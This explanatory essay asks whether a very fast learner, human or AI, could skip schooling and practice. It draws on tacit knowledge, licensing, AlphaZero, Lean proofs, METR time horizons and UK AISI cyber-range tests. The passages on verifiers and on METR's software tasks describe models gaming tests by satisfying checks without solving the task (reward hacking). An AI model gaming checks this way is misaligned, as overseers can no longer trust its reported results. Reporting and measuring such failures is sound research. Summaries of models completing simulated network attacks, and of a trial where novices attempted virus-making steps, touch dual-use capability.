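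In *Limits to Self-Organising Systems of Learning* (2010), Sugata Mitra and Ritu Dangwal describe Tamil-speaking village children who used a computer to study molecular biology in English. Without a teacher, their average test score rose from about 7% to 30%. It rose to about 50% after a local woman who knew no biology began to encourage them and ask what they had found. The study was small and had no randomly chosen comparison group, but it suggests that an interested adult can help even without knowing the subject.

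The child in the thought experiment would need less encouragement. A ten-week course takes persistence because the reward comes long after the effort, but a child who could complete it in ten minutes might finish before getting bored. Longer projects would still require persistence. Schools also look after children while their parents work, and a nine-year-old can't safely spend every day at home alone, however much they know.

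### What other people contribute

An article from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes new technologies, quotes researchers who found that babies take in more from a person in front of them than from the same person on a large television. A parent's gaze also shows a baby which things in a room deserve attention. The article adds that a varied scientific community can learn more than any one member, because each person has habits of thought that make some ideas easy to learn and others hard.

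However fast it is, a learner working alone may repeatedly overlook the same kind of mistake, with nobody to point it out. Ten thousand copies of one AI model would be more likely to share that weakness than ten thousand people would.

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan learned a great deal from a book but still benefited greatly from other people. At about sixteen, he obtained George Carr's *A Synopsis of Elementary Results in Pure and Applied Mathematics*, which lists thousands of theorems with little proof. He worked through them on his own and began discovering new ones. He neglected his other subjects, lost his college scholarship and never completed a degree in India.

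Carr's book was also incomplete. Ramanujan knew almost nothing of the theory of functions of complex numbers, which was by then central to the study of primes. Some of his formulas for counting primes were much less accurate than he believed. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy later estimated that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India repeated what others had discovered. With internet access, Ramanujan could have found most of that earlier work and the missing theory in a few days.

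In January 1913, Ramanujan sent Hardy pages of theorems. Other Cambridge mathematicians had shown little interest in his work, but Hardy recognised its quality and helped bring him to England in 1914. There Hardy taught him more about what counts as a proof, without trying to make him start over, and the two wrote papers together. In one, they found a formula for the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers. There are five ways for 4 (4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1) and almost four trillion for 200. The formula is extremely accurate even for large numbers, and Percy MacMahon checked its result for 200 by calculating the exact value by hand.

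A modern Ramanujan could get the missing textbooks online and check many of his proofs with software. He would find it harder to replace Hardy, a collaborator who had different strengths and knew which problems were important. He would still need someone with a reputation to read his letter and take it seriously.

Company matters to a child for its own sake, as well as for learning. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) found no sign that moving ahead in school had harmed the psychological well-being of participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at about age 50, although parents often worry that such children will be lonely among older pupils. Those participants still had classmates, whereas a child who read alone all day would have to find friends some other way.

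### Why employers pay for degrees

People with degrees tend to earn more, and economists have two main explanations. The human-capital account is that education makes people more productive, and employers pay for the extra productivity. The signalling account, which Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), is that a degree could raise pay even if students learned nothing useful. If able and persistent people find a degree easier to complete, employers can use it to identify them, which gives students a reason to get one.

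A fast learner who picked up the skills online as a child could eventually earn as much as a graduate if employers pay for skill. But if employers pay mainly for what a degree signals, the learner might not get an interview even after mastering everything on the course.

Supporters of the signalling account point out that the year in which a student graduates usually adds more to pay than an earlier year, though students presumably don't learn much more in it. But people who drop out just before the end may differ from those who finish. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) reduced this problem by studying the GED, a test for Americans who left high school without a diploma. Some states required higher scores than others, so people with the same score had the certificate in one state but not in another. Among young white people near the pass mark, the certificate raised earnings by 10% to 19%.

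*The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) found a different result by comparing students who barely passed their final high school exams with students who barely failed. The two groups had nearly the same skills, but those who passed were much more likely to get a diploma. The diploma had little or no effect on later earnings.

Perhaps the best evidence that education raises wages by building skills comes from Colombia. In 2006, the Universidad de los Andes cut the coursework for its economics degree by 20% and its business degree by 14%, without renaming either. Carolina Arteaga found in *The Effect of Human Capital on Earnings* (2018) that graduates' wages fell by about 16% in economics and 13% in business, although entering students were as good as before. If employers had cared only about the certificate, wages shouldn't have fallen so much.

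Both explanations are probably partly true, and their importance depends on the job. A programmer can show an employer working software, so a missing degree is a smaller obstacle. An employer hiring a manager has less direct evidence of ability and may care more about whether the applicant could tolerate four years of deadlines. A child who learned a degree's material in a week would not have shown that.

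### Legal requirements and AI examination results

A fast learner's skill may not be enough where the law requires school attendance or a licence. In Germany, children generally have to attend school, and parents can't simply teach them at home. English law requires parents to provide a suitable education, but they can do so outside school.

Most American states require would-be lawyers to attend law school before taking the bar examination. California also accepts four years of supervised study in a law office or judge's chambers. Doctors in the United States have no such alternative. They must earn a medical degree, pass examinations and complete supervised training. A fast learner who could already pass every examination would therefore still be years away from a licence in either profession.

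AI language models have already passed medical licensing exams and a simulated bar exam, but none has become a licensed doctor or lawyer, because a licence requires more than passing a test. OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4's bar exam score was around the top 10% of test takers. That comparison apparently included many people who had failed before, and Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) put the score at about the 48th percentile among people who had passed. Even by the lower estimate, GPT-4 knew as much of the law tested on the exam as many new lawyers.

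Norcini and colleagues (2014) compared the licensing exam scores of foreign-trained doctors in the United States with deaths among their hospital patients. Patients of higher-scoring doctors were slightly less likely to die. But every doctor in the study had completed years of supervised training, so a high score may predict less about a system that has had none.

In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues tested how well language models' medical knowledge helps the public. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

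Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't recognise the right answer when the model suggested it. An exam question usually includes all the relevant facts, but a real patient may not mention the pain in their arm unless asked. The models in this study, including GPT-4o, were from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but their exam scores wouldn't show whether they do.

AI did better when it advised health workers instead of patients. In 2025, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Health workers with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many patients later said they felt better. OpenAI also has an interest in favorable results. The health workers had already learned how to question and examine a patient,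 so the AI didn't need to do it.

A licence also makes somebody responsible for mistakes. In 2023, a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers submitted a court document with cases that ChatGPT had invented. A regulator can suspend a careless doctor, but would have to decide whom to hold responsible for an AI's mistakes. Governments can change licensing rules faster than a person can complete medical school. In early 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each renewal.

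### How much of a surgeon's training could reading replace?

An American general surgeon typically spends four years in college, four in medical school and five in residency, which is paid hospital training, for a total of 13 years. Roughly the first six years are spent mostly in classrooms, and the remaining seven mostly in supervised work with patients.

Suppose that a fast learner could do all the classroom work in no time:

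13 − (4 + 2) = 7 years

Even infinitely fast reading would therefore save less than half the training time, and the saving depends on the country. A British general surgeon typically trains for 15 years, with five in medical school, two in general hospital training and eight in surgical training. If about two of the medical school years are classroom work, removing them leaves 13. The saving is much smaller in Britain because students there usually enter medical school straight from secondary school, without earning a separate degree first.

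Some of the seven remaining American years might also be unnecessary. A resident needs to take part in at least 850 major operations, or between three and four a week over five years. A fast learner could reach that number in 85 weeks if a hospital gave them ten a week. Patients would have to agree, other trainees would get fewer operations, and someone would have to supervise every operation. Surgeons also need to see what happens to their patients afterwards, because a hernia repair that looks perfect at the end of the operation may fail two years later.

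## Skills that written instructions do not convey

A trainee surgeon who had memorised every textbook would know where to cut but might still cut too deep. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made famous the distinction between knowing *that* something is true and knowing *how* to do something. Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge.

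### Knowing that and knowing how

Ryle attacked the view, now called intellectualism, that knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts about it. One of his arguments, examined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is that this view leads to an infinite regress. If a chess player had to consider a fact before every intelligent move, they would have to consider that fact intelligently too, since it is easy to think of the wrong rule for a position. That would require considering another fact first, and so on, so the player could never make a move. The usual reply is that people use most of what they know without considering it. For example, someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without first thinking about the fact that this opens the door.

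A simpler objection is that someone can know a fact about how to swim and still be unable to swim. If an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too," the pupil learns such a fact but would still sink. Some intellectualists answer that the pupil knows the fact in the wrong form. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares the right form to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps small enough for the machine to execute. "Beat the egg whites to soft peaks" is a complete instruction for a cook, but not for someone who has never held a whisk.

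Ryle also observed that people pick up facts suddenly but skills by degrees. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," he wrote.

Both sides agree that the pupil would sink, so the outcome of the philosophical dispute doesn't matter to the fast learner. Pavese's comparison still suggests which instructions will work. An AI that reads about a new programming technique can usually carry out every step immediately, since each step consists of writing text, but a child who reads about welding can't yet hold the torch steady.

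### What people know but cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this kind of know-how tacit. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance.

In Polanyi's account, a skilled person relies on the parts of a performance while attending to the whole. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses. Studying the separate movements can help in training, but a learner who has practised every one of them must still discover how to coordinate them by trying, because a teacher's instructions never fully explain it.

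Polanyi thought recognition works in the same way. Medical students can learn a disease's symptoms from a book, but he considered this knowledge useless until they had applied it at the bedside. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated when he saw photographs of a suspected accomplice, then recognised the man in a film of him walking.

The Fuchs example also points to a weakness in the argument. Nobody could have described the man's walk well enough in words, but the film showed it. A learner can similarly learn to recognise something from examples, even if no expert can explain how. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a model on 129,450 labelled images without specifying which features to look for. The model then classified images of skin cancer about as well as 21 dermatologists.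 A fast learner could do the same wherever enough labelled examples are online.

### Why know-how stays unwritten

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied scientists since the early 1970s, thinks Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls them relational, somatic and collective, and adds that most real skills involve all three.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but someone may be keeping it secret, or an expert may not realise that a beginner needs to hear it. A recipe might leave out the size of the tin because its author owns only one. A very fast reader could recover a lot of this knowledge by comparing hundreds of recipes or asking the author. It would have more trouble with a secret that everyone who knew it had kept.

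Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the cyclist's balance. Collins believes that science could in principle describe it fully, but a description wouldn't help an ordinary cyclist, who has no time to work out the right correction while falling. He uses the example of cycling on the Moon to show that this limit depends on the kind of bodies people have. A bicycle would tip over about two and a half times more slowly in the Moon's gravity, which is a sixth of the Earth's, so a rider might have time to follow instructions. A learner who thought a thousand times faster would have a similar advantage on Earth, but their muscles would respond no faster than anyone else's, and they would still have to learn how those muscles respond.

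Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but whether a loaf is good enough depends on what people currently expect of bread. Collins sees no foreseeable way to write this knowledge down.

Language models are a difficult case for Collins because they have learned a good deal of social judgement from text, such as how to word a condolence letter. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) reply that the text leaves out the conversations in which experts form their opinions. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called it professionally done, but none chose to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised the style and subject as typical of people who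 reject relativity.

An AI could check several of those reasons, including the author's publication record and who cites the journal, but it couldn't find out what physicists said about a new idea over dinner last week. Collins and Thorne also count emails and text messages between colleagues as part of the conversation, so some of what they consider missing is written down but not public.

### Copying the TEA laser

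Collins's best-known evidence concerns the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) carbon dioxide laser. A working one is easy to recognise because its infrared beam can make a wall smoke. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, first operated one early in 1968 but kept it secret for two years.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British scientists tried to copy the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven laboratories that had built one or were building one. Two were government laboratories, including a defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon, and five were university departments. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread to Britain. The laser was not large or very expensive. Its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build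 another in a few days.

Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A fuller article appeared in *Applied Physics Letters* that June, and some scientists had unpublished drafts and internal reports. By the time Collins wrote, about thirteen new papers cited the original article every three months. But nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried.

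The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. They visited it, telephoned, or had somebody work there for a while. Even then, the first attempt often failed, and the builders had to call or visit again. Two scientists told Collins about failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

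Some of this was due to secrecy. A scientist at Origin told Collins that the information in a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". University scientists who saw each other as rivals answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing else. Grimbledon was far enough ahead to share more freely.

The builders also didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of the wire between a large capacitor, which stores the electrical charge, and the upper electrode. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and use a longer wire, and the laser wouldn't work.

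The reason is inductance, a circuit's resistance to changes in current, which increases with the length of the wire. In a simple circuit, the time the current takes to reach its peak is

t = (π/2) × √(L × C)

L is the inductance and C is the capacitance, the charge the capacitor stores per volt. The laser needs a pulse too short for an electric arc to form. If a long wire makes the inductance five times as large, the pulse takes √5 (about 2.2) times as long to peak.

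The physicists presumably knew this formula, which was in textbooks, but they had no reason to suspect the wire. A fast thinker might have done better by calculating the effect of everything the diagram left out, then testing the most likely problems. That would have been slow and tedious for a person, but not for a mind that works a thousand times faster.

The written instructions could also be too demanding. For another version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be shaped very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly by hand, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

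Collins doesn't claim that building the laser from text was impossible. Grimbledon and a French laboratory developed their own advanced versions within six months of Origin. He also chose a new, experimental field in which tacit knowledge would be easy to see. He later decided that much of what the builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge, which better articles could have supplied. In 1974 he wrote that the early articles mainly served to claim credit, but in 2021 he remembered "very good information in the journals". If his 1974 account is right, the builders' failures are stronger evidence of flaws in those articles than of the limits of writing.

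While Collins was doing his research, a much more detailed article appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to follow it, and began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

Other techniques have taken far longer to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western scientists did not manage to repeat them until 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

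### How instructions become skill

In the 1960s, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided the learning of a skill into three stages. In the first, a beginner follows rules. Someone learning to juggle, for example, throws the second ball when the first reaches its highest point. Reading or watching helps most at this stage, and the feedback is crude, because the balls land on the floor.

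With practice, a juggler makes smaller errors and notices them sooner. A bad throw feels wrong as the ball leaves the hand, so the juggler can correct the next throw without waiting to see where the ball lands. Polanyi describes a similar change in a blindfolded person learning to feel their way with a stick. At first they notice the stick jerking against their palm, but later they seem to feel the objects its tip touches.

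Eventually the movements become automatic, and the juggler can hold a conversation while juggling. The juggler may then be unable to explain what they do, which is one reason experts write incomplete instructions.

A fast learner could skip most of the time spent learning the rules of juggling, but the later stages depend on feedback from real throws. A ball thrown one metre up takes about 0.9 seconds to come down, however fast the juggler thinks. Ten thousand throws would therefore take about two and a half hours with one ball in the air at a time, while a learner who needed only a hundred would finish in a minute and a half. Needing fewer throws matters much more in juggling than reading quickly, though neither learner has to wait long. A baker who has to wait three hours for each loaf gets far fewer chances to learn in a day.

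### Henrich's stranded explorers

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human power comes more from know-how accumulated over generations than from individual intelligence. Some of his best evidence comes from European explorers who became stranded where other people lived comfortably.

In 1845, Sir John Franklin led two British naval ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island, learned from the Inuit how to dress and build shelters, and survived. *Limits to Learning* uses such expeditions to argue that knowledge is worth more than raw intelligence. It also presents a hypothetical choice between an IQ of 200, or even 400, and immediate access to every research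 paper of the next fifty years.

Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test of intelligence against culture, because more than a hundred sick men had to find food in a place that normally supported only small groups. But Amundsen's success is strong evidence that local know-how was extremely valuable.

One reply is that an AI inherits this culture through text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models to writing, print and internet search, which also give people access to what others have created. An AI trained on most of the written record has read anthropologists' descriptions of Inuit clothing, which Franklin had not. Henrich's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt the abilities of an intelligent machine that has read nothing than those of one that has read widely. If he is right about how much accumulated knowledge matters, a learner who can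 absorb centuries of it in a week should become very capable.

However, a child who had memorised those descriptions might still sew a parka that leaked. Traditional methods may also include steps whose purpose nobody wrote down or even knows. Some Amazonian peoples spend days preparing bitter cassava, which contains compounds that release cyanide. Boiling alone can remove the bitter taste but leave enough poison to cause illness years later. A clever reader who skipped the steps that seemed pointless would have no immediate sign of a mistake.

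### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, provides the most direct evidence on how far online information can replace a teacher in practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, participants could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received training only in safety and in how to use language models. The tasks represented steps in making a virus, because the researchers wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills.

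Seventy-six participants could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing human cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row represents four people with AI and five without, so the difference could easily be chance. The difference in the second row narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

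After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to show much more than that, because so few people completed the sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Biologists and experienced forecasters had also predicted rates that were too high, 27% and 12%.

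More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the sequence, even with up to 156 hours of laboratory time and all the equipment provided. But most of those with only the internet learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. Some failures on other tasks also had little to do with manual skill. On one task, the models often gave participants the wrong information about the materials they needed, which a more knowledgeable AI could correct.

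Those models already did well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers who ran the trial. But novices may leave out important facts or fail to notice a wrong answer, much like the members of the public in Bean's study of medical advice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture.

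The result applies to novices working with mid-2025 models. It doesn't show how much those models would help a trained biologist. It also doesn't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory, since the researchers supplied one and tested the tasks separately. The result is a poor guide to later models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models by October 2026.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

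### Video, live coaching and recorded expertise

Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some laboratory techniques better than text. A video of a working TEA laser would have shown where the capacitor was, even if the person filming thought its position unimportant. A fast learner could watch thousands of videos and notice what all the successful attempts had in common. But a video doesn't convey how hard to press, and it gives viewers no feedback if they are holding the tool incorrectly.

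An AI with a camera might be able to coach a learner through practical work. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists described the help they would like during such work. They wanted an assistant they could talk to while their hands were busy, with diagrams on a nearby screen, and generally wanted it to interrupt only for serious errors. These were interviews about imagined systems, so they don't show that coaching would work. One scientist said that some things are impossible to see by eye and "you have to train your muscle memory". A coach can shorten that training by pointing out mistakes sooner, but the learner still has to practice.

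Another possibility is to train a model on recordings of what experts do, so that the experts never have to explain it. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a person steered a two-armed robot through delicate jobs such as putting a battery into a remote control. With about ten minutes of demonstrations for each job, the robot could do several of them by itself 80% to 90% of the time. Other robots get much of their practice in simulation.

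Recordings of this kind can capture somatic and relational knowledge that the expert isn't aware of using. They are most useful for a machine whose arms and sensors match those that made the recording. A child would learn less from a file of motor positions, because human muscles need different commands. The recordings also have to include the right measurements. If a potter judges clay by how it drags against a fingertip, a camera above the wheel won't record that drag.

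## Practice that can be done inside a computer

A fast learner can turn knowledge into skill very quickly if it can practise on a computer, make many attempts that take little time or effort, and have a verifier score each one. Someone learning to juggle has to wait for every ball to come down, but someone learning to program can run a new program immediately and see whether it works.

### How many attempts fit into a day

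The amount of practice depends on how many copies of the learner work at once and how long each attempt takes:

attempts per day = copies × 86,400 / seconds per attempt

If 10,000 copies of an AI work around the clock and each spends ten minutes on a programming exercise, they make 1.44 million attempts a day. A student who did forty exercises a day would need almost a century to do as many. By contrast, testing a hundred battery cells at a time, when each takes 90 days to wear out, gives barely more than one result a day.

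Making this many attempts is useful only if something can pick out the good ones. If the AI solves a very hard exercise once in 10,000 tries, the day's 1.44 million attempts include about 144 solutions. A verifier can find them, and the training program can strengthen whatever led to them. Without a verifier, somebody would have to read all 1.44 million programs.

The verifier also has to be very accurate. If it accepts one in a thousand failed attempts, about 1,440 bad programs pass along with the 144 good ones. A model trained on these results would mostly learn to pass the test without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

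### AlphaZero's 44 million games

Chess is almost ideal for this kind of practice because its rules define the game completely. A game played inside a computer is a real game of chess, and the same rules determine who won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone.

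AlphaZero's neural network started with random weights, so it began by playing more or less at random. For each position, the network produces a set of move probabilities, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. Before each move, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, which gave it a better set of move probabilities, *π*. It played both sides. After a game ended with result *z*, the training program adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

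(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the forecast was wrong. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those the simulations produced, so the network gradually learns to suggest immediately the moves it previously needed a search to find. The last term discourages very large weights, *θ*, and *c* sets how strongly.

AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips, or about one game every 3.7 seconds on each chip. A person who played ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, when it had played perhaps 19 million games. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. In those games, Stockfish had to use exactly one minute per move and had little memory for storing positions it had already examined,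 which some chess programmers considered a handicap.

AlphaZero needed far more games to learn chess than a grandmaster plays in a lifetime. This hardly mattered, because DeepMind had enough chips to run them quickly.

The same method also produced very strong players of Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. But it was general only in a limited sense, because the researchers trained a separate network for each game. Nothing AlphaZero learned from 44 million games of chess carried over to Go.

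### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, as in chess, a computer can check the work, provided the proof is written formally enough. Mathematicians often use Lean for this, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or results already proved.

AI models produced many new proofs in 2026. In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, all with Lean proofs. In the announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company estimated that the tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000. People then helped write the papers.

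A much bigger result came in September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. Mathematicians had wondered about this for about 90 years. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to put it into Lean and check it.

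On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which the company gave a model about 4,000 problems. An average result took roughly three hours of computing. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, a single copy of the model would have needed about 500 days to work through the list, while 4,000 copies working in parallel could have finished in an afternoon.

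OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but it greatly affects how much work it took to find.

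Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a wrong sign that invalidated a central argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

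Even a successful Lean check doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof and finds that they follow different arguments in places. In one calculation, the written proof takes out the fourth power of a factor, while the Lean proof takes out its square. The written proof also relies there on an earlier publication that the Lean proof doesn't use. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But no computer has checked the written argument that a mathematician would study in the paper.

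Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The Lean version has about a million lines and the written version has 1,147 pages. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared the formal version with the problem and accepted the result on 10 November. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, but Lean saved them a great deal of work by letting them accept the result without following every step.

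The Yang–Mills proof also drew on earlier written work, extending techniques that Rutgers University researcher Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished this half of the problem by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half, which concerns the masses of particles, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If he is right, practice may accomplish less without earlier work like Balaban's to read and build on.

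Mathematicians can't use Lean to judge which results are worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### Software and the limits of METR's time horizons

Programming is another skill that an AI can practise very quickly, because a test suite can check a program seconds after the AI writes it. METR tracks how well models do at software tasks by estimating their time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do a task that the model is expected to complete half the time.

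To estimate it, METR times people on each task and has each model try the task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It then fits a curve that can be written as:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 0.7, the model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and about a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

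*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated a time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since late 2024, they have doubled faster, about every four months.

The models are now too capable for the test to measure reliably. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but someone would have to pay experts to spend days on each one. Comparisons with earlier models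 are also incomplete. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available.

All these tasks involve software or research, so the results don't show what a model could do in a law office, for example. Even in software, code that passes its tests isn't always good enough to use. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but when METR examined the passing code by hand, none of it was ready to use. Some of it was badly organised or lacked documentation. Newer models are much better programmers, but they can still learn to satisfy the tests and neglect everything else.

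### Simulated network attacks

Attacks on computer networks are also easy to practise digitally. A researcher can build a copy of a company's network, let an AI attack it, and reset it afterwards. A program can check whether the attacker reached its goal.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on such networks and on shorter cybersecurity tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of the shorter tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded this trend.

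AISI soon had the same difficulty as METR. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without this limit, the models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate their horizons.

On the simulated networks, models have to complete a whole attack. Mythos Preview was the first AI to finish one 32-step simulation, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

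An attacker that succeeds three times in ten and can start again after every failure has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and AISI gave the models their initial access. A real company might notice the first failed attack and block the next one. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations, which should give a better idea of how well the models' skills would work against a defended network.

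### Research that no program can grade

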